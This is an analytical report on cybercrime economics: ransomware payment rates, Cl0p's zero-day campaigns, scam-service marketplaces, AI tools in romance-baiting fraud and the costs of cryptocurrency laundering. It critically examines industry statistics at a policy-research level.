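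Chainalysis publishes its yearly totals the following February, so the evidence for 2026 is still partial. *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (inside-it.ch, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of the year, only 6% more than a year earlier. Claims then reached a record in the third quarter. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) describes payments in that quarter by clients of GuidePoint, a security company that negotiates for victims. GuidePoint handled 29 cases, up from 18 a year before, but the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21%. About nine clients had paid an average of $240,000 the year before, compared with about six who paid an average of $321,000 in 2026. Total payments therefore fell 11%, from $2.2 million to $1.9 million, even though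 the number of cases rose 61%. Six payments are too few to prove much, but the pattern matches what Chainalysis found for 2025.

Groups took in about a third less per claimed victim in 2025 than in 2024, because revenue was flat while claimed victims rose by half. This is the closest public figure to a return on effort. It doesn't measure profit, since the cost of an attack may have fallen too, and victims are hard to count.

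### What the 28% payment rate measures

Chainalysis puts the share of ransoms paid in 2025 at 28%, "potentially" a record low, but does not give its formula. It most likely divided the number of payments it traced by the number of victims named on leak sites. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) reports nearly 8,000 leak-site events for the year. If so, there were about 2,240 payments, averaging $366,000. That average is plausible because it is close to the roughly $377,000 average paid in the third quarter of 2025 by clients of Coveware, a firm that helps ransomware victims respond, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*.

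Leak sites make a poor denominator for the payment rate because they mostly list victims who did not pay. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google's threat-intelligence group, explains that criminals typically post a victim only after the victim has refused to negotiate or broken off talks. Most payers are therefore in the numerator but not in the denominator. Adding 2,240 payers to the 8,000 posts in the denominator would lower the rate from 28% to 22%.

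Posting only the victims who refuse to pay also exaggerates the decline in the payment rate, because each victim who refuses instead of paying both removes a payment and adds a post. If payers never appeared on leak sites, the published fall from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025 would really be a fall from 44% to 22% of all victims. The rate would still have halved, which is very bad for the groups' business.

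Other errors are harder to correct. Sadayappan and colleagues found groups that invented victims or reposted old ones. For a few weeks around the start of 2025, the busiest leak site belonged to FunkSec, and many of its attacks seem to have involved little more than a compromised website. Firms counting in good faith also reach different totals. For the third quarter of 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks, a figure from the research firm Comparitech. GuidePoint counted 2,760, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Check Point's figure of 2,830.

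A survey of victims by the security company Sophos (2026) found a much higher payment rate. Among organisations whose data was encrypted, 48% paid, close to the four-year average of 50%. But attackers encrypted data in only 56% of attacks, so these payers make up 27% of all the organisations attacked. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the payment rate for victims of data theft alone at 15% in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. Part of the overall decline may therefore come from criminals' move towards theft without encryption. Companies that have lost the use of their files seem about as likely to pay as they were four years ago.

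### Why the median payment rose

The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose by 368% in 2025, from $12,738 to $59,556, although the total hardly changed. A median can rise sharply when small payments disappear, even if nobody pays more than before.

Suppose seven victims pay $4,000, $6,000, $10,000, $13,000, $60,000, $200,000 and $1 million. The median is $13,000 and the total is about $1.29 million. The next year, the two who paid least refuse to pay, and everyone else pays the same amount as before. The median rises to $60,000, and the total falls by less than 1%.

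Chainalysis's other figures fit this explanation. If the payment rate fell from 63% to 29% while claims rose by half, the number of payments fell by about 31%, close to the two-in-seven drop in the example. The average payment would then have risen by only about a third. Groups also do not seem to have been demanding more, since Sophos found the median demand fell from $1.3 million to $698,000 in a year.

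Jackie Koven, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, gave a different reason in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Koven thought a few unusually high payments were a more likely cause than a return to targeting very large companies. But such payments mainly raise the average. If the richest victim in the example paid $10 million instead of $1 million, the median would not change. The loss of small payments is a better explanation, though only the full list of payments could confirm it.

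In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176% to $1.88 million while the median halved to $150,000. Coveware attributes the gap to a handful of large payments, especially from law firms whose confidential records had been stolen by a group called Silent Ransom. A quarter like this can leave one or two groups with plenty to invest while the typical group earns less. Flat revenue across the trade therefore doesn't rule out a reinvestment loop in its richest groups.

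### Cl0p's five campaigns

Cl0p is one of those richest groups, and it offers the clearest test of what bought capability returns, because it has run much the same campaign five times. It obtains a zero-day in a program that many organisations use to store or transfer files, and copies as much data as it can before anyone notices. Then it demands money from each organisation separately. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the results from the firm's own cases. Multiplying its payment rates by its victim counts gives the number of organisations that probably paid:

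| Campaign | Organisations affected | Payment rate | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, early 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000 to 3,000, directly or indirectly | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None seen | Probably few |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, late 2025 | Hundreds | Very low | Probably few |

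The Accellion campaign was an excellent investment. Coveware cites reports that the exploit sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and thinks Cl0p likely earned tens of millions. If the exploit cost $300,000, even $10 million would have been more than thirty times the price. Coveware describes buying a zero-day as part of Cl0p's method, but there is no public information on what the later exploits cost or whether Cl0p found some of them itself.

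MOVEit had at least thirteen times as many victims as GoAnywhere, but at most a few times as many payers. The count of 2,000 to 3,000 victims includes organisations that lost data only because a supplier used MOVEit, and Cl0p may never have dealt with many of them. If the 2.5% payment rate applies only to the thousand or so direct victims, about 25 paid, no more than after Accellion.

Cl0p made up for the low payment rate in its MOVEit campaign by demanding more from each victim. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), published while the campaign was still running, estimated that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from it, and that the few victims who paid were paying several times the global average of $740,144. If 25 victims paid, the average would be $3 million to $4 million each, or four to five times the global average, which fits Coveware's description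 well. If 50 to 75 paid, it would be $1 million to $2 million each, which fits less well. MOVEit was probably Cl0p's most profitable campaign.

The next two campaigns went much worse. The data from Cleo was not very sensitive, which might have been bad luck. But the Oracle data was sensitive, and most victims could not work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken. In 2021 that would have made many of them pay, but this time very few did. Coveware thinks this is because companies and their lawyers had learned how little they get for the money. A company that pays still has to notify regulators and may still face lawsuits, and the criminals may keep the data anyway. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that victims had paid the group to delete. Each group that breaks its promise makes victims less willing to pay all the others, and no single group can restore that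 trust by spending money.

Even so, the exploits may have paid for themselves. If a victim who pays gives $1 million on average, one payer among several hundred victims covers a $500,000 exploit, though not the weeks of work that go with it. Coveware could easily have missed a few payers, because it sees only its own clients. If 20 of the Cleo victims were its clients, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them paid, even if 14% of all victims did. After Cleo, Cl0p at least thought another campaign was worth trying.

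The pace of Cl0p's campaigns is better evidence than its payment rates of whether profit led to growth. A group in a strong reinvestment loop should have run more or better campaigns after MOVEit. Cl0p ran three in the two and a half years up to MOVEit and two in the next two and a half. Lack of money didn't hold it back, because the low estimate of its MOVEit revenue would have bought 250 exploits at $300,000 each. Its members may have kept the money, or the group may have spent it on something that nobody outside has noticed. Suitable flaws may also be scarce at any price. The group had already struggled to deal with MOVEit's victims, so another thousand victims would have been of little use without more negotiators.

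A zero-day of this kind gives attackers access to many victims at once, but little power over each. In its 2023 report, Coveware describes the expected profit of an attack as the chance of payment multiplied by the likely ransom, and argues that both depend mainly on how badly the attack disrupts the victim. Encryption stops a company from working, which theft usually doesn't do, but it takes skilled people days or weeks inside each network, and they all want a share of the ransom. Cl0p saved on that labour by stealing data in bulk, but lost much of its leverage.

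Other groups have done well without such purchases. In mid-2025 Akira attacked record numbers of mid-sized companies through a single flaw. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the approach as cheap, with lower demands but a higher payment rate than average. Silent Ransom needs no software flaw. Its members phone law-firm staff while posing as technical support, and sometimes walk into the office and ask to use a computer. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) predicts that most of the hundred largest American law firms will have been hit by the time the campaign ends. Persuasive callers and well-chosen victims brought Silent Ransom larger payments than Cl0p seems to have received from its latest zero-day.

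Cl0p is also atypical. Cisco Talos (2023), the network company's security research arm, called it highly unusual for a ransomware group to exploit zero-days consistently. By 2025 Sadayappan and colleagues saw signs of several groups doing so, but most of the flaws in the break-ins they investigated had become public before 2025. Black Basta's hesitation over buying zero-days looks sensible given how little Cl0p's later campaigns seem to have earned.

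### Cheaper access to networks

Ransomware groups also buy access to companies' networks. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price of this access fell 69%, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

Cheaper access helps attackers if most purchases lead to no ransom. An affiliate who keeps 80% of a median ransom gets about $47,600. That would buy access to 33 companies at the 2023 price, so the affiliate would lose money unless at least one in 33 paid. At the 2026 price, one in 108 is enough. Cheaper access can therefore keep an affiliate in business as victims become less willing to pay, and it helps explain why attacks can rise by half without revenue growing.

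But the price of access may have fallen partly because its quality did. Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of "cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning access that lets the buyer do little. It attributes the glut to automation, AI-assisted tools and the huge number of stolen passwords in circulation. Access that gives control of a large company's whole network still sells at a premium. If a $439 purchase is only a third as likely to lead to a ransom as a $1,427 one was, the affiliate still spends about as much on access for each ransom.

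Falling ransom payment rates, as well as oversupply, may have pushed down the price of access, because buyers who expect less from each victim will offer less. Darkweb IQ's count of privately offered access peaked at 1,127 in June 2025 and had dropped to 675 by January 2026, only 4% more than a year earlier. Yet prices seem to have kept falling, from the 2025 average of about $671 reported by the SANS Institute to $439. However, private offers are only part of the market, and the two averages may cover different goods.

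The brokers themselves have gained little from automation. Chainalysis traced about $14 million to them in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024. Each broker can break into more companies for the same effort, but competition among them has passed much of the benefit to their customers. Ransomware payments were nearly 58 times the brokers' income, which Chainalysis takes as a sign of a substantial return on investment. The ratio shows that access is a small cost, but it is not a rate of return, because many attackers never use a broker, brokers also buy from one another, and the calculation leaves out every other expense, including the labour of the attack.

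### When criminals innovate

In their RUSI commentary on ransomware, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl describe innovation in cybercrime as usually "a response to a closed revenue stream" rather than a result of being rich. They compare most groups to badly run start-ups that ship whatever works. On this view, members keep most of the profit, and capability grows when profit is under threat. If a reinvestment loop drove capability, it would grow fastest when profits were high.

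Lyne and MacColl's main evidence is the rise of ransomware in the late 2010s. The attacks used methods that criminals had already used for nearly a decade to rob bank customers, but the business methods were new. Groups turned from individuals to organisations, which could pay more, and adjusted their demands to each victim. They also divided the work among specialists and built up names that victims would recognise. This supports the claim that new business methods matter more than new technical ones. It is weaker support for the claim about closed revenue streams, because Lyne and MacColl also list cryptocurrency as a cause, and this new technology gave criminals a much better way to get paid.

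Cl0p's history only partly fits the argument. The group began its bulk thefts in early 2021. Reported ransomware payments hit a record that year, according to FinCEN, so falling revenue across the trade can't have forced the change, although Cl0p's own earnings at the time are unknown. Its higher demands during MOVEit fit better, since fewer and fewer victims of data theft were paying. If the argument held, Cl0p would have changed its method again after the Cleo campaign, but it ran the same kind of campaign again. In February 2026, Coveware still expected extortion groups to change methods, perhaps by returning to encryption. Google's investigators had handled one case in 2025 in which someone deployed Cl0p's ransomware, their first such case since 2020.

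Lyne and MacColl doubt that many new software flaws found by AI would help ransomware groups much, because access to victims isn't what limits them. The campaigns strongly support this view. MOVEit gave Cl0p far more victims than it had ever had, but few of them paid. Cheaper zero-days would lower the cost of such campaigns without giving victims any more reason to pay. Zero-days would help more if attackers used them to get in and encrypt files, or if AI took over sorting stolen data and negotiating.

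Falling returns could push groups towards AI. Lyne and MacColl expect little use of autonomous AI agents unless existing methods become much less profitable, and by some measures that decline has begun. Sadayappan and colleagues think that margins have probably shrunk and that groups are responding with new targets and new technology, including AI. They mention three ransomware services that reportedly offer affiliates AI features. Global has a chat assistant for negotiations, Chaos has a chatbot of uncertain purpose, and Bert is said to search stolen data for material that could be used to pressure victims. Much of this may be advertising, and none of these features is an autonomous agent.

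None of the three services offering these features belongs to Qilin or Akira, the brands that dominated 2025. If profit paid for innovation, the richest groups should be the first to offer them. Smaller services have a greater need for a selling point to attract affiliates, and a chatbot is a cheap one. But Akira doesn't advertise its programme publicly, so it could be using AI heavily without outsiders knowing. The three examples are weak evidence about who adopts AI first, but they suggest that a group can add such tools without first collecting a large ransom.

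## Fraud services and the return on AI tools in scams

Fraud groups can add AI tools even more easily than ransomware groups, because specialists sell nearly every part of a scam. A scam centre that spends nothing on development can still get better at fraud if its suppliers spend some of what it pays them on improving their products. The reinvestment loop would then involve the whole market rather than a single group, but it would still depend on AI tools raising profits. The evidence that they do is much weaker than it appears from the most quoted figures.

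### What a scam centre buys

In romance baiting, also called pig butchering, a worker befriends a stranger online and over several weeks leads them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in South-East Asia. Low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, made up 115 of them. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

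A scam centre starts with a list of people to contact. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic, traces these lists to data breaches, data brokers and scraped social media. Next, the centre needs false identities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the documents behind a dating or social-media profile often cost $70 to $100. Managers supply the scripts and the character. One survivor had to play a successful woman in her thirties. The character worked in the beauty industry because few men would ask about it in detail.

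If the victim wants a video call, the centre uses a stand-in or face-swapping software, and voice cloning can disguise the caller's voice. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of the fake investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. The victim's money then moves through bank accounts in other people's names and through laundering networks.

All this takes a lot of labour. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and won their trust. The other 13% were senior staff who persuaded victims to hand over their money, laundered it and ran the technology.

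### Escrow and the ripper tax

Each purchase exposes the buyer to the ripper tax, the cost of dealing with sellers who may be cheats. Guarantee marketplaces, which usually operate in Chinese-language Telegram groups, reduce this cost by holding the buyer's money. The blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs describes the procedure in *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. A vendor first leaves a deposit with the marketplace, often thousands of dollars for cybercrime services and tens of thousands for laundering. For each purchase, an administrator brings the buyer and vendor into a chat room and holds the payment in escrow until the vendor delivers. If the vendor cheats, the administrator can compensate the buyer from the deposit. Most payments are in USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin.

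In the accounting model, escrow raises *e*, the capability each dollar buys. It probably helps new groups most, because a newcomer to a guarantee marketplace needs little more than money, whereas Black Basta's leader relied on contacts built over many years.

### How one group's costs become another's investment

Payments for tools count as running costs in that model, so a scam centre whose owners take all the profit has a reinvestment rate of zero. The same payments are revenue for the vendor. Suppose 100 centres each pay $10,000 for face-swapping software, and the vendor spends a fifth of the resulting $1 million on improving it. Each centre benefits from $200,000 of development for $10,000, without reinvesting any profit. If the better software then earns the centres more money, they can buy more next time, and capability compounds across the market.

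Software suits this arrangement because a vendor can sell the same product to any number of customers. Lighthouse sells phishing kits with templates for fake websites that imitate real organisations. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee that customers had used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites in 20 days. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports that Lighthouse received a little over $1.5 million from 7,000 deposits, against about $1 billion in scam takings. At that rate, scammers pay Lighthouse only about 15 cents for every $100 they steal, which leaves it little to spend on development.

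Toolmakers as a whole receive a larger share. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) reports Chainalysis research showing that scam-technology vendors received at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, about 3% of the $12 billion that Chainalysis estimates scams took that year. If vendors spent a third of this money on development, about 1% of scam takings would go into improving tools. Even 1% could matter, because many buyers share each improvement.

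The Hacker News also reports that AI vendors' revenue grew by 1,900% a year, compounded, from 2021 to 2024. Growth of 1,900% multiplies revenue by 20, so three such years would multiply it by 8,000. If AI vendors took in no more than $375.9 million in 2024, they would have taken in less than $47,000 in 2021. That is possible, but 1,900% is more likely the growth over the whole period, or about 170% a year. Neither growth rate measures how much money AI vendors had to invest.

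The marketplaces have made the clearest investments in this trade. Huione Group, the Cambodian conglomerate behind the largest of them, bought 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, five months before Telegram banned Huione's own marketplace. Xinbi Guarantee, another rival, began promoting a separate messaging app and payment wallet in June 2025. Both moves mainly protected against losing access to Telegram, so they preserved existing capability more than they added to it. Gressel and colleagues found that some scam syndicates had in-house software teams, including AI specialists, that built new deepfake and translation systems. It is unknown how much those teams cost or how much they earned for the syndicates.

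TRM Labs argues in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that Russian-language drug markets reinvest their profits, "creating exponential growth". Their receipts rose by about 20% in 2025, to $1.6 billion. One year's rise can't show that growth is exponential, and some of it may be business taken from independent drug sellers, whose sales fell by more than 60% in the same year. The rise also isn't strong evidence of reinvestment, since many other things could cause it.

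### Huione Guarantee and its successors

Huione Guarantee opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion before it closed, according to RUSI. Silk Road, the best-known early dark-web drug market, handled $216 million. Much of Huione's total was probably money laundering, which moves large sums for a small fee, so the total greatly overstates what scammers spent on tools.

Vendors on such marketplaces did little to hide what they were selling. Burns Koven lists victim data, web hosting, social-media accounts, face-altering technology and AI software. The AI vendors that Chainalysis follows sell face-swapping programs, deepfake tools and language models. Some merchants also sold electrified shackles for controlling captive workers. Prices for the AI tools are harder to find, but The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* mentions a deepfake identity service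 at about $20. If that price is typical, even a very small scam could afford such a service.

In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut Huione Group off from the American financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to the group's marketplace, Huione Guarantee. Payments to the marketplace fell almost to zero, but its merchants moved to another, Tudou. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that Elliptic found in June that Tudou's receipts already matched Huione's earlier volume. Telegram also banned Xinbi, which opened new channels. By TRM Labs' count, Xinbi's daily receipts nearly doubled between May and December. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* quotes Elliptic figures showing that Tudou and Xinbi eventually handled close to $2 billion a month combined. At that pace, the two markets handled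 as much in six days as all scam-technology vendors had received in all of 2024.

The next closure seems to have done more damage. Tudou shut in early 2026, after Cambodian and Chinese police arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, which the US and UK accuse of running forced-labour scam compounds. In a commentary published some months later, Robinson put Xinbi's trade at $35 million a day, or a little over $1 billion a month, about half of what Tudou and Xinbi had handled together. Smaller marketplaces took some of the rest, so total trade must have fallen by less than half, if it fell at all.

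On 9 September 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on Xinbi and seized $52.8 million, about a day and a half of trade at the earlier rate (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). The marketplace's main Telegram channel also disappeared. Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors at the time and had processed at least $24 billion. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gives a total of more than $36 billion, but the firm seems to count money both when it arrives and when it leaves. Earlier in the year, its figure for Xinbi's total volume, $17.9 billion, was almost exactly double its figure for receipts, $8.9 billion. Xinbi told users that it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this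 very difficult.

Many vendors can survive the loss of a marketplace. Most advertise on several, according to Burns Koven, and Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles one that worked on both Xinbi and a smaller competitor, Dabai Guarantee. Such a vendor may lose its deposit and good reviews when a marketplace closes, but it keeps its software and skills.

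### Scams that pay AI vendors

Chainalysis found that scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had visible links to Chinese AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such links. INTERPOL's estimate that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable probably comes from this comparison, but Chainalysis measured revenue, not profit.

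Scams with links to AI vendors had a median daily revenue of $4,838, compared with $518 for other scams, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. Both figures are about nine times higher, so each transfer brought in roughly the same amount ($138 compared with $133, an approximation that divides a median by an average). Burns Koven suggests that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first suggestion better, since more persuasive scammers should be able to get larger payments as well as more of them.

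Chainalysis compared different operations, so its result doesn't show "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", as The Next Web describes it. Large operations have more money for tools and more use for them, and Chainalysis's figures could arise even if AI tools had no effect. For example, 14 large scams might take $4 million each and 74 small ones $400,000 each. If seven of the large scams and two of the small ones bought from an AI vendor, the buyers would average $3.2 million and the rest $719,000, which are the figures Chainalysis reports. A large operation also makes more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to notice one that went to an AI vendor.

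Other results from Chainalysis make this explanation more likely. Burns Koven reports that scams using phishing kits are 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and that those buying social-media accounts in bulk are 238 times as effective. The ratios are probably this large because many scams are tiny, while anyone who buys supplies in bulk is already running a sizeable business. If they instead measured the effect of the purchases, a batch of fake accounts would help a scammer about fifty times as much as AI does, which seems less plausible.

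Another error makes the measured gap too small if AI does raise takings. Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, as Burns Koven points out, so Chainalysis counts their operations among the scams without AI links. A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, alongside similar operations that never made one. Chainalysis could probably run this test, because the blockchain records the date of every payment.

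### Tests on people instead of wallets

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 respondents said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described early attempts at automation, such as having one worker run several chats at once with a model's help. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main obstacle to replacing workers with AI was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

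That may have changed as models became cheaper and better. TRM Labs reports in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (August 2026) that conversations with victims have moved from scripted human operators to AI chat. Chainalysis's data offer a way to check how far this has gone. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year, when many of the people running them are on holiday. If AI takes over the conversations, this drop should shrink, unless its main cause is the absence of launderers and senior staff.

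Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win a stranger's trust as well as a person could. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners whom they believed to be human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also rated the AI higher for trust, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

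The gap in compliance is less certain. Every volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity tool, so some of the gap may come from the difference in apps.

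Real scammers would probably have done better than the university employees, because they have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. But the models were also much weaker than those available now. Despite these problems, the trial is better causal evidence than Chainalysis's comparison, because the same people dealt with both partners, although it measured willingness to install a free app and nobody was asked for money.

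Winning the trust of more victims might not increase takings in proportion. All the insiders agreed that syndicates leave the final stage, when the victim hands over money, to senior specialists. The 300-person division had about 39 senior staff, some of whom had other duties. If AI brought in two and a half times as many trusting victims, takings could rise by the same factor only if the senior staff had time to deal with them all. Otherwise, the division would gain mainly by employing fewer of the other 261 people.

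### Total losses and the spread of AI

If AI had raised takings several times over across the trade, total losses should have risen sharply by now. The available series disagree even on whether they rose:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, cryptocurrency sent to fraud | $38 billion | $35 billion | −8% |
| Chainalysis, cryptocurrency scams, figures as of January 2026 | $12 billion | At least $14 billion | +17% |
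| Chainalysis, first estimate for each year | $9.9 billion | At least $14 billion | +41% |
| Romance-baiting losses reported to the FBI | $5.8 billion | $7.2 billion | +24% |

These series cover only part of the problem. Robinson cites an estimate that losses to all online scams worldwide reached $442 billion in 2025, more than twelve times TRM Labs' total for cryptocurrency.

TRM Labs warns against treating the 8% fall it recorded as a real decline. It had verified $23 billion of the $35 billion, and the rest came from victims' complaints, which can arrive weeks or months late. Late reports can explain the fall because they affect the most recent year most, and the 2025 total would have to rise by only 9% to overtake 2024. But TRM Labs was still giving the figure as $35 billion in August 2026, so either few late reports had come in or it had not updated the total. The firm also mentions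 a common claim that up to 85% of scamming goes uncounted. That cannot explain the fall by itself, because if the same share went uncounted every year, the recorded total would fall only if the true total did.

PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that Chainalysis raised its estimate of what cryptocurrency scams took in 2024 from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, an increase of 21%. The same percentage increase would bring the 2025 estimate to about $17 billion, which is what Chainalysis expects. Revisions can be even larger when a firm starts counting new kinds of criminals. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis nearly doubled its 2023 figure for all illicit cryptocurrency, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, largely by adding groups such as the vendors on Huione. Cryptocurrency scams therefore probably took more in 2025 than in 2024,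 though it is hard to say how much more.

Measures of AI use have risen much faster, partly because of what they count. TRM Labs found that AI-enabled scam activity grew by roughly 500% in a year, and that the share of scam reports involving AI has grown about thirteenfold since 2022. The second figure includes scams that use AI only as bait, such as fake AI trading bots. Among cryptocurrency scams with active websites, 17% claim to sell AI products, which a scammer can do without using AI. An existing scam can also be counted as AI-enabled once its workers start using a chatbot, even if it takes in no more money than before.

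Even the fastest growth in the table is too slow for AI to have multiplied takings by 4.5 for a large share of scams. If scams earning a quarter of the 2024 total had adopted AI in 2025 and each had then taken 4.5 times as much, total losses would have risen by 88%, with nothing else changed. Either far fewer scams adopted AI that year, or it helped them much less, or the scams that adopted it took many of their victims from other scammers.

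Competition for victims probably explains part of it. The number of romance-baiting scams that TRM Labs tracks grew by 164% in the year to August 2026, while losses reported to the FBI grew by 24% from 2024 to 2025. If both rates applied to the same scams over the same period, average losses per scam would have fallen by about half. The comparison is rough, since the FBI figures rely on victims reporting to an American agency, while TRM Labs tracks scams worldwide. Still, ransomware shows a similar pattern, with many more attacks but hardly any more revenue.

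The types of scam that grew in 2025 also provide little evidence that AI raised scam revenue. TRM Labs reports that pyramid and Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, took $6.1 billion, 49% more than in 2024. If the $35 billion total includes that figure, revenue from all other fraud fell by about 15%. That category includes romance scams, in which AI handles much of the conversation with victims. Enforcement may have contributed to the fall, since the US and UK imposed sanctions on Prince Group late in the year. Late reports may also reverse some of it.

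AI could also raise scam centres' profits without raising victims' losses. A centre that takes $10 million a year and spends $4 million on workers would earn $2 million more if AI halved that cost. The extra $2 million would be available for reinvestment but would not appear in data on scam losses. The saving is probably much smaller in centres that rely on trafficked workers, whom insiders described as cheaper than AI.

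## Laundering and how much money is left to invest

Higher profits help a scam centre or a ransomware group grow only if it can spend them. Most of the money arrives as cryptocurrency, and nearly every step of turning it into cash costs money. In the accounting model, *f* is the share of profit that a group loses to laundering fees, freezes and seizures. For most groups it is probably between 10% and 30%, close to the 20% assumed in the worked example. A group can lose half if the whole cryptocurrency industry is watching the theft.

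### From a wallet to cash

The issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze it in a particular wallet, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could do this. Stablecoins made up 84% of verified payments to fraud schemes in 2025, according to TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*. Scammers are therefore more exposed to freezing than ransomware groups that collect bitcoin. But the issuer has to learn about the crime in time to freeze the money, and many fraud victims take weeks to report it.

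A launderer can move funds beyond a stablecoin issuer's control by swapping the stablecoins for ether on a decentralised exchange, a program that trades one coin for another without identifying the customer. Fees are usually below 1%. Selling a large amount quickly costs more because each purchase of ether raises the price of the next.

The launderer then moves the money across blockchains. After North Korean hackers stole almost $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, 95% of the money passed through decentralised services. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* estimates that 86% of the stolen ether was converted to bitcoin within a month. Few operators along such a route can stop a payment, and some say they have no power to do so. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in March 2025 that only about 3% of the money had been frozen.

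Somebody eventually has to exchange the stolen coins for ordinary money. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a RUSI study based on 25 interviews with exchanges, banks, investigators and officials, describes third parties who buy stolen coins at a discount and cash them out themselves. This discount matters more to *f* than swap fees do, but is much harder to measure. A broker who takes on the risk that the coins will be frozen has to charge at least enough to cover the coins they expect to lose.

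Launderers need an account to sell coins on an ordinary exchange, preferably one in someone else's name. Accounts used to be easy to open. In 2020 North Korean hackers stole about $5.4 million from Eterbase, a Slovak exchange, and converted it through at least two dozen anonymous accounts at Binance, the world's largest exchange. They needed only encrypted email addresses to open the accounts, according to The Block's *New report sheds light on how North Korean hackers used Binance* (2022). Identity checks at exchanges have since pushed launderers towards money mules, who sell or lend their identities.

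Launderers also sell in small lots. One exchange employee told Owen and També about sales of roughly $7,000 at a time to individual buyers. ZeroShadow, a company that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, saw lots as small as $30,000, which limited how much the launderers could lose in any one freeze. At $30,000 each, the Bybit money would make nearly 50,000 lots, which helps explain why the launderers worked around the clock.

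Controls at exchanges are still far from complete. ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean up claims left out key crime stats* reports that Binance accounts took in more than $400 million from Huione Group after Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking US money-laundering laws. Another $900 million came from a platform that North Korean hackers were using to launder stolen money, though not all of that was necessarily the hackers'.

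A broker at the end of the chain can hand over banknotes or pay into a bank account. In March 2025, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs argued that this step was North Korea's bottleneck. TRM calculated that the country had stolen more than $5 billion since 2017 and would have needed to cash out at least $51 million a month, far more than its launderers could handle (reported in Cryptonewz, 2025). Redbord thought this was why so much of the money sat in wallets for years.

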